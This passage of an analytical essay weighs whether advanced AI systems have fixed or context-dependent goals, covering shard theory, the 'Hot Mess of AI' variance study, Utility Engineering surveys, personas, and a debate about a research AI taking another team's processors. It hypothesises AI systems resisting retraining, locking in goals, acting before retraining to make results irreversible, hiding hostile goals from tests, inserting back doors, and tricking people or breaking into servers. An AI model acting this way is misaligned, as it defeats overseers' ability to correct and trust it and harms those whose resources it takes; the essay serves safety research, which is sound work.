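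Katja Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay for the research project AI Impacts, that coherence arguments can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out any. She adds that an agent can look coherent to an observer and still be in conflict internally. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

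Grace also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that justified the upgrade. Someone could invent a utility function that made this sequence ideal. But if the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each decision, it has a reason to change how it decides.

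She expects an agent that reforms itself to end up much as it was, with less conflict. If it used to accept anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to twitch in a particular order. Because it wastes less, it will usually push harder in one direction, just as a car gets further with one driver than with two who take turns and want to go to different places. This answers Shah about what is likely, provided the agent has preferences that it would itself see as conflicting.

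Changing preferences don't always conflict in that way. Grace concedes that an agent isn't incoherent if it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. A trader could sell it a red ball for fourteen blue ones on Tuesday, buy the red one back for eleven on Wednesday and gain three blue balls a week. The trades alone don't show whether the trader is exploiting the agent. If the agent wanted a red ball only for Tuesday, the three blue balls are a rental fee. If on Tuesday it wanted to keep the red ball for good, the trader is exploiting it.

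Yudkowsky answers Shah that if developers reward an AI for results that arrive later, behaviour that goes in circles will score badly and training will remove it. Critics accept this, but they point out that the argument now depends on an assumption about what developers reward. One of them imagines a school stock market in which the pupils care only about making the price show 69 or 666, and nobody takes the easy profits. A defender of coherence arguments replies that such pupils would soon run out of money and that traders who wanted profits would take over the market. That reply works for agents that have to compete for resources, but an AI whose owner pays all its costs may face much less of this pressure.

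### Values that wake up in particular situations

Shard theory, by contrast, was originated in part by Alex Turner, who led the work on why most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In this theory, training strengthens whatever computations led to reward in particular situations, so a mind ends up with many "shards" of value, each active in situations like those that formed it. A man may be generous with his friends and ruthless at chess without needing one overall goal that determines when to be which. Supporters add that humans became far more capable than other apes although their goals change throughout their lives, so great ability doesn't seem to require one fixed ranking of goals.

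They also give an account of reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own goals. Suppose a woman's values rule out stealing and killing but give little guidance on which charity to support. To choose one, she might adopt utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. When she notices that following it would sometimes mean stealing, she applies it only to charity or revises it. She keeps her old values and adds one for a new context. On this account, an AI could reflect at length and still have values that depend on its situation.

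At least one supporter concedes that reflection would make a mind more coherent. If the mind's parts are intelligent enough, they should agree on a policy that no part could improve for itself without making another worse off. From the outside, the mind would then act as though it had a utility function. Alice's two forms have reason to merge in this way.

But two parties can stop wasting effort without agreeing on a complete ranking. Suppose Alice's forms adopt a rule that nothing on the farm changes unless both approve. If the gate is open and the lamps are lit, each form has 20 points, and both agree to shut the gate and put out the lamps. If the gate is already shut and the lamps are lit, the human has 100 points and vetoes every change. If the gate is open and the lamps are dark, the werewolf has 100 points and does the same. Alice therefore keeps whichever of these two arrangements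 she starts with. A small gift to both forms wouldn't get her to switch, though it would if she were indifferent between the two. No trader can lead her in a circle, because each change she accepts leaves both forms better off.

Coherence arguments therefore support some settlement between conflicting goals more strongly than they support a single utility function. The veto still has to apply in every context, so it becomes a permanent feature of Alice even though her wants can still change.

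It is harder to say how much shard theory predicts. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo complains that it is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He sees it mainly as a new description of a common assumption among machine-learning researchers that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. If he is right, the theory gives a reason to doubt that training produces a master goal but doesn't predict how a much more capable network would handle conflicts between its rules.

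Proponents of the third position, who expect goals to vary with context, suggest that an agent might not want to settle the conflict. If its preferences are part of its identity, the way they change may be too. Replacing them all with the preferences of one moment could then seem like a kind of self-destruction. Alice, for example, might refuse a cure because being a werewolf is part of who she is. With the numbers above, human-Alice would prefer continued conflict to the merger only if she valued keeping this part of herself at more than 40 points a year.

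An AI of this kind would still want different things in different contexts, but it wouldn't be easy to correct. In every context it would want to go on changing in its own way, so it would have as much reason to resist retraining as a paperclip maximiser does. People might still influence it, as the same writers propose, by changing its surroundings to create contexts in which it wants something harmless. The AI could object to that too if it cared which contexts it encountered.

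### Foresight, means and concern

Grace notes that incoherence puts pressure on an agent or its maker only if they can notice the problem, care about it and act on it. Much the same is true of changing goals.

| What the agent lacks | What it has reason to do about the change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Prevent it, or bargain with the goal it will have later |
| Foresight | Nothing, since it plans as if its present goal would last |
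| The means to alter itself | Act on the world before the change comes |
| Concern for what happens afterwards | Nothing, since only the present matters to it |

Even if an agent doesn't foresee that its goals will change, it can still use the money and computers it already has to pursue its next goal. An agent that doesn't care what happens after the change can still do great damage before it.

An agent that foresees a change in its goals and can't stop it has a reason to act before the change happens. Suppose human-Alice has no cure and no chains, but can weld the gate shut, which takes 15 points off her score. She then gets 80 points because the gate stays shut all year, and 10 because the lamps are lit for half the year. Subtracting the 15 points for welding and another 5 for relighting the lamps leaves her with 70 points instead of 40. The werewolf's score drops from 40 to 35. Similarly,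 an AI that expected its developers to retrain it next week, and couldn't prevent it, would have a reason to act this week and make the results hard to reverse. Frequently changing an AI's goals would not make it safe if it could foresee each change.

Other people may stabilize an agent's goals even if the agent lacks the foresight, means and concern to do so itself. In Grace's example, an owner would never pay $13 for a red ball, but the owner's AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner therefore has a reason to make the AI's preferences steadier. Competition may have the same effect if companies whose AI systems waste less money drive out the rest.

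Nobody knows how strong these forces are. Grace observes that they have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first AI systems with human-level general ability will behave like utility maximisers from the claim that superintelligent ones will. The forces seem to grow with ability, so the second claim could be true even if the first is false. In that case, there might be years in which highly capable systems still had goals that varied.

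### Whether fixing the goal is the dangerous step

If an agent does fix its goal, the outcome depends heavily on which goal it has at that moment. Suppose an AI gets a new goal with each task, and 1 per cent of these goals would lead to catastrophe if the AI pursued them for years. As long as the goals keep changing, a bad one lasts only until the next task. But if the AI gains the ability to make its current goal permanent, and uses it while it has a bad goal, it could go on to pursue that goal for years.

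If it were equally likely to do so whatever it wanted, there would be a 1 per cent chance that the permanent goal was a dangerous one. But an AI that is translating a letter gains nothing by wanting to translate it for ever, while an AI that wants to reshape the world needs years to do it. Let $h$ be the share of dangerous goals, $a$ the chance that the AI fixes a dangerous goal when it has one, and $b$ the chance that it fixes any other goal. If it keeps getting new goals until it fixes one, the chance that this one is dangerous is

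$$\frac{h\,a}{h\,a + (1-h)\,b}.$$

With $h = 0.01$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, this comes to about 50 per cent. If the AI never fixed harmless goals in place, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of fixing a dangerous one in place within 300 tasks. Developers who watched it do a hundred tasks might have seen nothing wrong in ninety-nine of them.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the goals are independent, that the AI can alter itself during every task, and that nobody notices when it does. Developers could lower the risk most directly by preventing the AI from altering itself. But the example shows why an average over contexts may be a poor guide to the risk from an agent that can make its goal in one context permanent.

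Merging several goals is safer only if some of them include concern for those affected. The sheep are safe under Alice's new utility function because her human form took part in the bargain. Her neighbours, who would like the lamps lit, get nothing because they had no part in it. The merger also ends the conflict that had been slowing Alice down.

This may all happen gradually. Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to start out unstable and become more stable through training, self-modification or both, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. Developers might welcome each step, since an assistant that contradicts itself is a worse product.

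Those who expect goals to vary with context reply that an AI would find it very hard to keep its own goal from changing. It would have to make sure that it wanted the same thing in situations it had never met, which its designers had failed to do. This is a good reason to doubt that any agent could fix its goal permanently, but partial success could still make a large difference. In the 500-step plan, cutting the chance of a new goal at each step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the original goal's chance of lasting to the end from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent.

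## Language models and the evidence for fixed goals

An AI can lock in a goal only if training has given it one. Proponents of the third position think training rarely produces a goal that stays the same across contexts. They offer several mathematical arguments for this and point to current language models. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent these models are, and their results seem at first to conflict.

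### Counting the possible goals

The simplest mathematical argument is to count utility functions. Suppose there are three outcomes, and a utility function scores each one 0 or 1. There are $2^3 = 8$ such functions. If the scores can also depend on which of four contexts the agent is in, each function assigns twelve scores, one for each pair of outcome and context, so there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible functions. Only 8 of these, or one in 512, give the same scores in every context.

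This slightly undercounts fixed goals. A function that scores every outcome 0 in one context and every outcome 1 in another ranks the outcomes equally in both, so its ranking doesn't change. Including such functions raises the number of fixed goals from 8 to 22. If we consider only an agent's favourite outcome in each context, there are 81 possible combinations, and 3 of them have the same favourite in every context.

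These corrections matter little once there are many contexts. With ten contexts, only one function in 134 million gives the same scores in all of them. For a language model, every possible prompt is a context. Memory multiplies the number of contexts, since an agent that receives one of two signals at each step could have any of 1,024 histories after ten steps. Proponents add that a robot's goals might change because someone opened a panel on its back, which the robot wouldn't notice. They conclude that a randomly initialised network, which is where training starts, almost certainly has context-dependent goals.

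The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if every function is equally likely. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt and usually responds to similar prompts in similar ways, so its scores aren't set separately for each context. Suppose each of the other three contexts has a 90 per cent chance of inheriting the scores of the first, and otherwise gets one of the eight sets at random. The chance that all four contexts have the same scores is then 76 per cent instead of one in 512.

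This chance falls to 44 per cent with ten contexts and is practically zero with a thousand, so a fixed function could still be rare. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the network computes its scores without using the context at all, the chance of a fixed function is at least 10 per cent however many contexts there are.

Training also moves the network from its random starting point towards whatever earns reward. Thorstad's objection to shuffled rewards applies here too, because developers don't choose a model's function at random. A count that ignored training would make useful models look impossible, because the function that assigns each context the goal the user asked for is also just one of the 4,096. Yet developers have had considerable success in training models to follow instructions.

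### Two agents that take the same route

An agent can walk from room A through B and C to D either by wanting D or by only ever wanting the next room. Proponents consider the next-room agent simpler because it only has to react correctly in each room, whereas the agent that wants D has to know how the rooms connect and plan a route. Since both earn the same reward, proponents expect training to produce next-room agents unless something prevents it.

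This is plausible for a single corridor. But suppose developers train an agent in a maze with 10,000 rooms and 20,000 doorways, and each task names a different destination. Memorising the right next room for every combination of location and destination would take about 100 million entries, while planning requires only a map of the doorways and a method for searching it. The more varied the tasks, the more simplicity favours planning.

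The two agents also behave differently when the building changes. If developers lock the door between B and C and open a new one from B straight to D, the agent that wants D walks through it. The next-room agent still wants C while it is in B, so it looks for another way into C and gets its reward late or not at all. Training that included many such changes would tend to eliminate the next-room agent.

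However, an agent that always wanted room 17 would fail nearly every task in the maze. The most successful agent wants whichever room the instructions name, and finds a way round any locked door. Varied training therefore tends to produce something like the mercenary general. It gives us a reason to expect consequentialist agents, but not agents with the same goal in every task.

One could redescribe this agent's objective as the single fixed goal of being in whichever room the instructions name. As with the shifting drinker, the redescription matters only if the agent would try to control its context, in this case by getting itself easier instructions. If the agent never has the chance to do that in training, we can't learn from training whether it would. Proponents acknowledge that behaviour in training can't settle such questions, and that somebody would have to examine what the network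 is computing.

### An agent that spirals towards its goal

Proponents also make a geometric argument. They picture an arrow at every possible state of the world, showing the direction the agent pushes the world from there. If the agent always wants the same thing, they say, the arrows must form a gradient, meaning there is some landscape on which every arrow points straight uphill. Gradients are a tiny minority of all possible patterns of arrows, so proponents conclude that agents with fixed goals should be just as rare.

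But an agent can pursue a fixed goal without going straight uphill. Suppose an agent at position $(x, y)$ wants to reach the origin, and moves with speeds

$$x' = -x - y, \qquad y' = x - y.$$

It always walks at 45 degrees to the direct line home, so it spirals inwards. Its squared distance from the origin, $r^2 = x^2 + y^2$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}r^2 = 2x(-x-y) + 2y(x-y) = -2r^2.$$

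The distance therefore shrinks wherever the agent starts. If it starts a kilometre away, one full turn of the spiral brings it within two metres of the origin.

These arrows are not the gradient of any landscape. In a gradient, $x'$ changes with $y$ at the same rate as $y'$ changes with $x$. Here $x'$ falls by 1 for each unit increase in $y$, while $y'$ rises by 1 for each unit increase in $x$. Yet the agent ranks positions the same way wherever it is, since nearer the origin is always better.

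Having a fixed goal restricts where an agent tries to end up much more than how it gets there. A sailor zigzags to reach a point upwind, and a walker may turn away from home to go round a lake. Almost any small change to a gradient makes it no longer a gradient, but the spiralling agent would still get home if we tilted all its arrows by a few degrees. So we can infer little about how rare fixed goals are from how rare gradients are. A gradient doesn't prove that an agent has a fixed goal either, because the next-room agent moves along the corridor exactly as the agent that wants D does.

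### Why no AI has tried to kill everyone

Proponents also say that if the classic argument were right, we should already have seen language models make some clumsy attempts to destroy humanity, and we have seen none that was serious and spontaneous. These models can explain what human extinction is, were trained on stories about AI takeovers, and can write and run software. People run thousands of agents based on them, sometimes with full access to a computer and no supervision.

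This counts against the idea that current models share one reckless, hostile goal. It is much weaker evidence against a patient agent, which would have a reason to wait if it expected that acting now would fail and lead people to retrain it. It is also little evidence against models having fixed goals that are harmless, or harmful ones that they lack the ability to pursue. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to measure how consistent the models are.

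### Giving a model the same question thirty times

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to learn whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

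$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the researchers' term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 when the model's answers vary but are right on average.

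For programming tasks, they checked the model's code with unit tests, small programs that each pass or fail it. If the code passes a certain test in a fraction $p$ of the runs, the split is

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and the error-incoherence for that test is simply $p$. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9.

An agent might write sound code in nine runs out of ten and, in the others, insert the same carefully designed back door, which makes the test fail. By this measure, its errors would be 90 per cent incoherent, even though every failure follows the same competent plan. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't show that an agent is confused when it fails.

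In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they let the Anthropic and OpenAI models give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. Other versions of the split gave similar patterns.

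### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The clearest result is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across all the main types of task. In an example that the researchers picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run when asked a question about being disconnected.

Difficulty alone could have lowered error-incoherence, so this result wasn't guaranteed. A model that fails a unit test every time, for example, has an error-incoherence of 0. Some readers thought the result was obvious because models reason for longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them, but those mistakes don't have to be less consistent.

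Hägele and colleagues also tried to control for difficulty. For each science question, they divided a model's answers into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but errors were much less consistent in the group with more reasoning. They found the same pattern when they divided the programming runs by number of actions.

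For example, suppose short runs always pass one test and always fail another, while long runs pass each test half the time. Both pass half the tests on average, but the error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

The control doesn't establish that reasoning for longer causes the inconsistency. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could end at any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. This explanation weakens any inference about whether the models have goals, but the practical problem remains, because an agent on a long job has many chances to reach a plausible wrong conclusion.

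Raising the limit on reasoning in the models' settings made every model except Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers helped much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If bias accounted for 20 per cent of a model's error and variance for 80 per cent, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance's share of the remaining error to about 11 per cent.

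Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the real world, because it can't undo them and try again. But it could consider each decision several times before acting and follow the majority. Suppose a plan requires ten correct decisions and an agent gets each one right 75 per cent of the time. The plan succeeds less than 6 per cent of the time. If the agent instead takes the majority of 30 independent attempts at each decision, the plan succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. An unreliable model could therefore be part of a fairly reliable system, provided that its errors on each decision are independent and the right option is the one it picks most often.

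### Whether larger models are messier

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models gave more accurate answers overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers call this second trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

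Hägele and colleagues write in the study's abstract that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM objects to this emphasis. He points out that the errors of larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions, and he thinks most of the opposite trends look like noise. In a summary of the study on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the data better.

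RobertM also objects that error-incoherence measures variance only as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Error-incoherence rises from 20 to 67 per cent, even though the larger model's answers vary less and its total error is 1.5 rather than 10. RobertM remarks that a rock is extremely coherent by the same measure.

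The study's strongest evidence that larger models are messier comes from an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

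RobertM replies that the small networks missed the bottom because they were unable to reach it, not because they had a different goal. David Johnston, who defends the study in the discussion below RobertM's post, still sees the result as some evidence that models learn the right target early. The result is weak evidence about fixed goals, though, because every training example headed for the same point, which gave the networks no chance to learn different goals for different contexts.

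The researchers also cite an older survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. A commenter accepts that this may be true in some sense, since Google was probably better coordinated when it had ten employees, but argues that a civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to a nematode than next to humans, even if the nematode were much more coherent.

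### Accidents or the wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down as a result.

They support this with a version of the counting argument. They write that systems that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all systems that change over time, so a system picked at random would almost never be one. RobertM had Claude Opus 4.5 write the rebuttal. According to the rebuttal, systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, but language models do it because developers train them to. Developers are now working hard to build systems that can finish long, difficult projects. Amodei likewise writes that the "long-term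 coherence" of AI systems increases as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it.

Johnston gives a better reason for connecting inconsistent errors with safety. Many people who expect a catastrophe think an AI's general ability to get things done will develop faster than its concern for what humans want. Such an AI would know how to get what it wanted, so its failures by human standards should usually be consistent. If advanced models mostly failed at random, that would count somewhat against their theory. But Johnston would describe the study as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AIs will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

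An AI hiding a hostile goal would weaken even this inference, since it would answer the test questions correctly and its goal would add nothing to the measured error. RobertM makes this objection, and it seems right, because the study can reveal a disposition only if that disposition causes errors on the tests.

The study also leaves out the kind of failure that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which an agent competently pursues an objective that its designers got wrong. Hägele and colleagues split the bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks, which had clear correct answers. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, this gap would come to make up most of the error as models become more capable. On that view, the power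 company's agent would fail more consistently as it improved.

A member of the team responded to the criticism by saying that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team member also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

The more precise name also clarifies why the study can't settle whether a model's goals depend on context. The researchers repeated the same question, changing only the random choices in the model's output and, for some tasks, the worked examples before the question. A mercenary who always obeyed his current employer would make the same errors on every repetition and score 0, even if a question from another employer would have changed his goal completely.

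An agent with a fixed goal could also get a high score. A rock-paper-scissors player facing a skilled opponent does best by choosing at random, even though he wants to win every time. Mistakes can look like changes of goal too. One man buys ice cream and no longer wants it when he gets home, while another gets lost on the way to the shop. If we record only whether each man ate ice cream, we can't tell which of them changed his mind.

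### Evidence that models have coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected models' choices across many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for them. They report that the models' preferences were surprisingly coherent, and that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

Agreement of this kind would be very unlikely if a model chose at random. Suppose someone asks a model to choose between the outcomes in every possible pair from a list of ten, which takes 45 questions. Its answers fit a ranking only if they never form a circle, as the preferences of Omohundro's traveller do. Answers chosen by coin toss would fit a ranking perfectly about once in ten million attempts. Even a rough fit would therefore be good evidence that something other than chance determines the model's answers.

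Mazeika and colleagues sampled the preferences independently, so the model couldn't have made its answers agree by remembering earlier ones. The agreement must have come from the model or from the part of the prompt that stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a model's wants in one conversation are unrelated to its wants in another.

Coherent answers to a survey are weaker evidence that a model keeps the same preferences when its situation changes a lot. The factory machine would give perfectly coherent answers under the green light, and equally coherent answers with the opposite ranking under the red light. A model could likewise have one coherent set of preferences while answering a survey as a helpful assistant, and another while playing a ruthless businessman or halfway through a week-long programming job. A survey tests whether preferences stay the same across contexts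 only if it varies the context.

Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected show how unstable a single stated preference can be even when the context stays the same. This instability can coexist with a coherent ranking. Suppose a model prefers staying connected, and its answers reflect that preference in 75 per cent of runs. In more than 99 per cent of samples of 30 answers, the majority will show the preference. *The Hot Mess of AI* and *Utility Engineering* could therefore both be right about the same model.

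An agent with such a noisy preference could still make steady progress. If it moves towards its goal in 75 per cent of steps and away from it in the rest, it will be about 250 steps closer after 500 steps, so it takes twice as long as a perfectly reliable agent would. Inconsistency protects people much better when a single mistake would ruin the agent's plan.

A model's choices in a survey also may not predict what it does. *Utility Engineering* opens by asking whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions. Consistent answers alone don't settle this, because a model could have learned from its training data how a certain kind of person would rank the options, without using that ranking when it plans. The paper argues that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it as it becomes more autonomous. That would follow if the preferences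 it reports guide its actions, but a survey can't show that they do.

### Personas

Amodei's account of personas could explain how a model gives coherent survey answers even though its goals vary. The model could answer as coherently as a person while playing one character, then give different but equally coherent answers while playing another.

Whether this makes a model's objective vary with context depends on how firmly training selects one character. If later training gave a model one stable character in all circumstances, its objective could be nearly constant, even if that character had many motives. But Amodei writes that training may select more than one persona, and that models are known to show different personalities in different circumstances.

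He also thinks training can teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so that the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goals alone. A model that had learned to ask permission before using more computers might do so whatever its task was. This is one way an AI whose goals change from task to task could be predictable and safe, if it kept the habit in unfamiliar situations.

But a persona can also be dangerous. Amodei suggests that a model might have a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Such a model would seek power without first reasoning that power helps with its goals. He also imagines models with paranoid or violent personalities.

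Behaviour that varies with circumstances is also harder to test. Suppose a destructive persona appears in one conversation in a thousand. A developer who checks 200 typical conversations has an 82 per cent chance of never encountering it, but it would appear about a thousand times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. If the persona appears only in situations that the developer never thinks to test, checking more typical conversations won't reveal it.

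The evidence from personas is therefore stronger against the view that an AI has one narrow goal than for any particular alternative. To learn how constant a model's preferences are, researchers would have to change its persona or its task and see which preferences stay the same.

### Measuring whether preferences persist

Neither repeated tests nor a single survey would do this, as four imaginary agents show.

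| Agent | Errors when people repeat a task | Answers to a preference survey |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants staples, but often makes careless mistakes | Mostly inconsistent | One ranking, visible after averaging |
| Wants paperclips or staples depending on the lamp, and never makes mistakes | The same each time under a given light | One clear ranking under each light, reversed between them |
| Always wants power, and hides it | Few | One ranking, which is a lie |
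| Wants to help in nine runs out of ten, and carries out the same sabotage in the tenth | Mostly inconsistent | Mostly the helpful ranking |

A direct test would ask a model to compare every pair of outcomes from a set of ten, first as an assistant and then while it plays another character, follows a different prompt or works on a long task. If the model had the same objective in any two of these contexts, its rankings would agree on all 45 pairs, apart from random errors, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on about half. Each outcome would again need a complete description, so that a change in the facts isn't mistaken for a change in preference.

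An average over all the pairs could still be misleading. Suppose a model's rankings as an assistant and as a businessman agree on only 27 of the 45 pairs. Its objective plainly depends on the context, but those 27 might include every pair in which one outcome gives the model more computing power than the other. The model would then have the same reason to acquire computers in both roles.

Researchers would also have to check whether the model acts on its answers. They could ask it whether it would rather finish a task or let people shut it down, and then give it a task with a real shutdown command, as Google DeepMind's team did with Gemini. They would have to vary the wording of the instructions as well, since Gemini's compliance depended heavily on it.

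## A research agent that needs more computing power

Even if we knew everything a model wants in each context, we still wouldn't know what it would do to get it. Suppose a company gives an AI a six-month machine learning research project, and halfway through the AI runs short of processors. It knows that another team's server has some, and it knows how people break into servers. We could know that it wants to finish the project and still not know whether it would consider taking those processors.

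Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debate this example at length in *Context dependent consequentialism*. Gillen thinks an AI able to finish the project would very probably consider it. MacDermott thinks a superhumanly useful AI might never see a reason to. They published the dialogue unfinished, after each had conceded some points.

Gillen describes how the AI might take the processors. It realises that it needs more computing power, looks for sources and finds the server. It then tries one method after another, such as searching every file it can open for passwords, asking people for access, tricking them into giving it, or exploiting a program it has permission to run. If nothing works, it looks for processors elsewhere or for a way to do without them.

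### Two ways of being goal-directed

In the exchange that led to *Context-dependent consequentialism*, MacDermott distinguished two properties that people call goal-directedness. An AI with the first has one fixed goal and works capably towards it in every context. An AI with the second can work capably towards goals, but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. He thinks great ability requires only the second property, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen replied that the second is unstable, because an AI that reflected on its goals would not leave them dependent on context.

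MacDermott also uses "context-dependent goals" for goals that explain only some of an AI's choices. An AI's wish for good results might explain why it ran one experiment and not another, but not why it ran an experiment at all when it could have broken into the server. He says he is bundling this with having a goal in some contexts and not in others, and admits that the term is confusing. An AI that never thinks of the server is limited in how it pursues its goal, while one that forgets about the research when the project ends is limited in when it has the goal. Nearly all of the dialogue is about the first kind of limit.

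### Habits with arbitrary limits

MacDermott accepts that a six-month project requires an AI to choose an objective, break it into parts, test its ideas and revise its plans. He asks whether an AI could do all this without being willing to do anything to get the results. Gillen first took him to mean an AI with a rule against certain strategies. Gillen thinks such an AI could exist and remain stable, because the rule would be part of what it wanted, just as the results were. But he expects developers to find the right rule as hard to instil as the right goal.

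MacDermott meant something looser. Suppose the AI learns by imitating people, picking up their tactics and learning to combine them in new ways. If nobody in its training data took someone else's processors, it might not think of taking them.

His argument depends on a gap between what an AI knows and what it uses in planning. An AI might choose chess moves by looking ahead, yet tell jokes by repeating ones it has come across, without regard to their effect. Language models also sometimes recall a fact in only one direction. MacDermott's example is a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It could trick Cruise into thinking it knew his mother much more easily than it could trick her into thinking it knew her son. The research AI might similarly know all about breaking into servers and never connect this with its shortage of computing power.

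He also doubts that an AI must reason more about consequences to become more capable. Two chess programs could search through possible moves in the same way, but one evaluates the resulting positions with excellent learned estimates and the other with a few crude rules. The first plays far better, though its search is no more goal-directed. Research ability might grow the same way, through better habits.

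This is a real possibility, but an AI that has never thought of theft is much less safe than one that refuses to steal. An AI that refuses would also reject kinds of theft it had never encountered. One that has never thought of theft may steal as soon as something suggests the idea, such as an error message that lists idle processors on another team's machine.

### The habit of getting round obstacles

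Gillen argues that research trains the habit that would lead an AI to the server. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out where to get it and use it. An AI good enough to make discoveries must have practised this in thousands of different situations, so the habit should be very general. He asks why an AI that usually looks for whatever its plan lacks would fail to do so in this one case. It might not know at first how to get into the server, but it would know how to find out.

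Memorised plans are least useful when an obstacle is entirely new. Gillen calls the ability to keep pursuing a goal despite such obstacles "robust planning", and thinks language models mostly lacked it at the time of the dialogue. He says that if developers do produce it, we should predict the AI's behaviour from its planning rather than from the quirks of the underlying network.

Gillen's most effective argument is that in any genuinely novel six-month project, he could find more than ten steps that differ from the training data more than stealing the processors does. An AI that could manage those steps should also manage the theft. MacDermott said he couldn't refute this and needed to think about it. Gillen conceded that he couldn't define "different" precisely and that there ought to be a better way to justify the claim.

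The comparison is good evidence about what the AI could do. MacDermott wanted to discuss what it would tend to do, and Gillen agreed that this was what he had meant. The novelty of an action is a poor guide to whether someone will tend to do it. Many scientists have had original ideas, but very few have committed burglary, even though burglary takes no originality. An AI that learned from their work might learn their reluctance to steal along with their methods.

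Gillen allows for this when he later restates MacDermott's view in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. In that version, training builds patterns such as "things a person wouldn't do" deep into the AI's thinking. As a result, the AI doesn't take the processors, even though doing so would be easy and important and nobody trained it not to.

### "Blah", the letter g and a style of research

MacDermott offers three thought experiments to show that training can shape what an AI does without working through its goals.

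In the first, developers train a model to output only "blah" whenever its prompt contains that word, and to do research otherwise. He doubts that the model would search for the best strategy for saying "blah", and thinks it would more likely learn a simple rule that bypasses its planning. Gillen suggested other possibilities, such as that the model might find "blah" beautiful or fear punishment for leaving it out. He added that the same network produces every word, which is some reason to expect the same planning everywhere. Gillen eventually told MacDermott that he had changed his mind about single words, but he remained doubtful about longer stretches of behaviour.

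In the second, developers forbid the model to use the letter g in its written reasoning. It might use synonyms or replace the g with another letter. But it would probably also become a little less likely to use techniques with names like "graph aggregation", and its goals would not explain this. Gillen accepted this for problems with many solutions. He would expect the model to find the solution to a problem that had only one, no matter how many g's it contained, because a model that missed such solutions would have lost a lot of reward in training.

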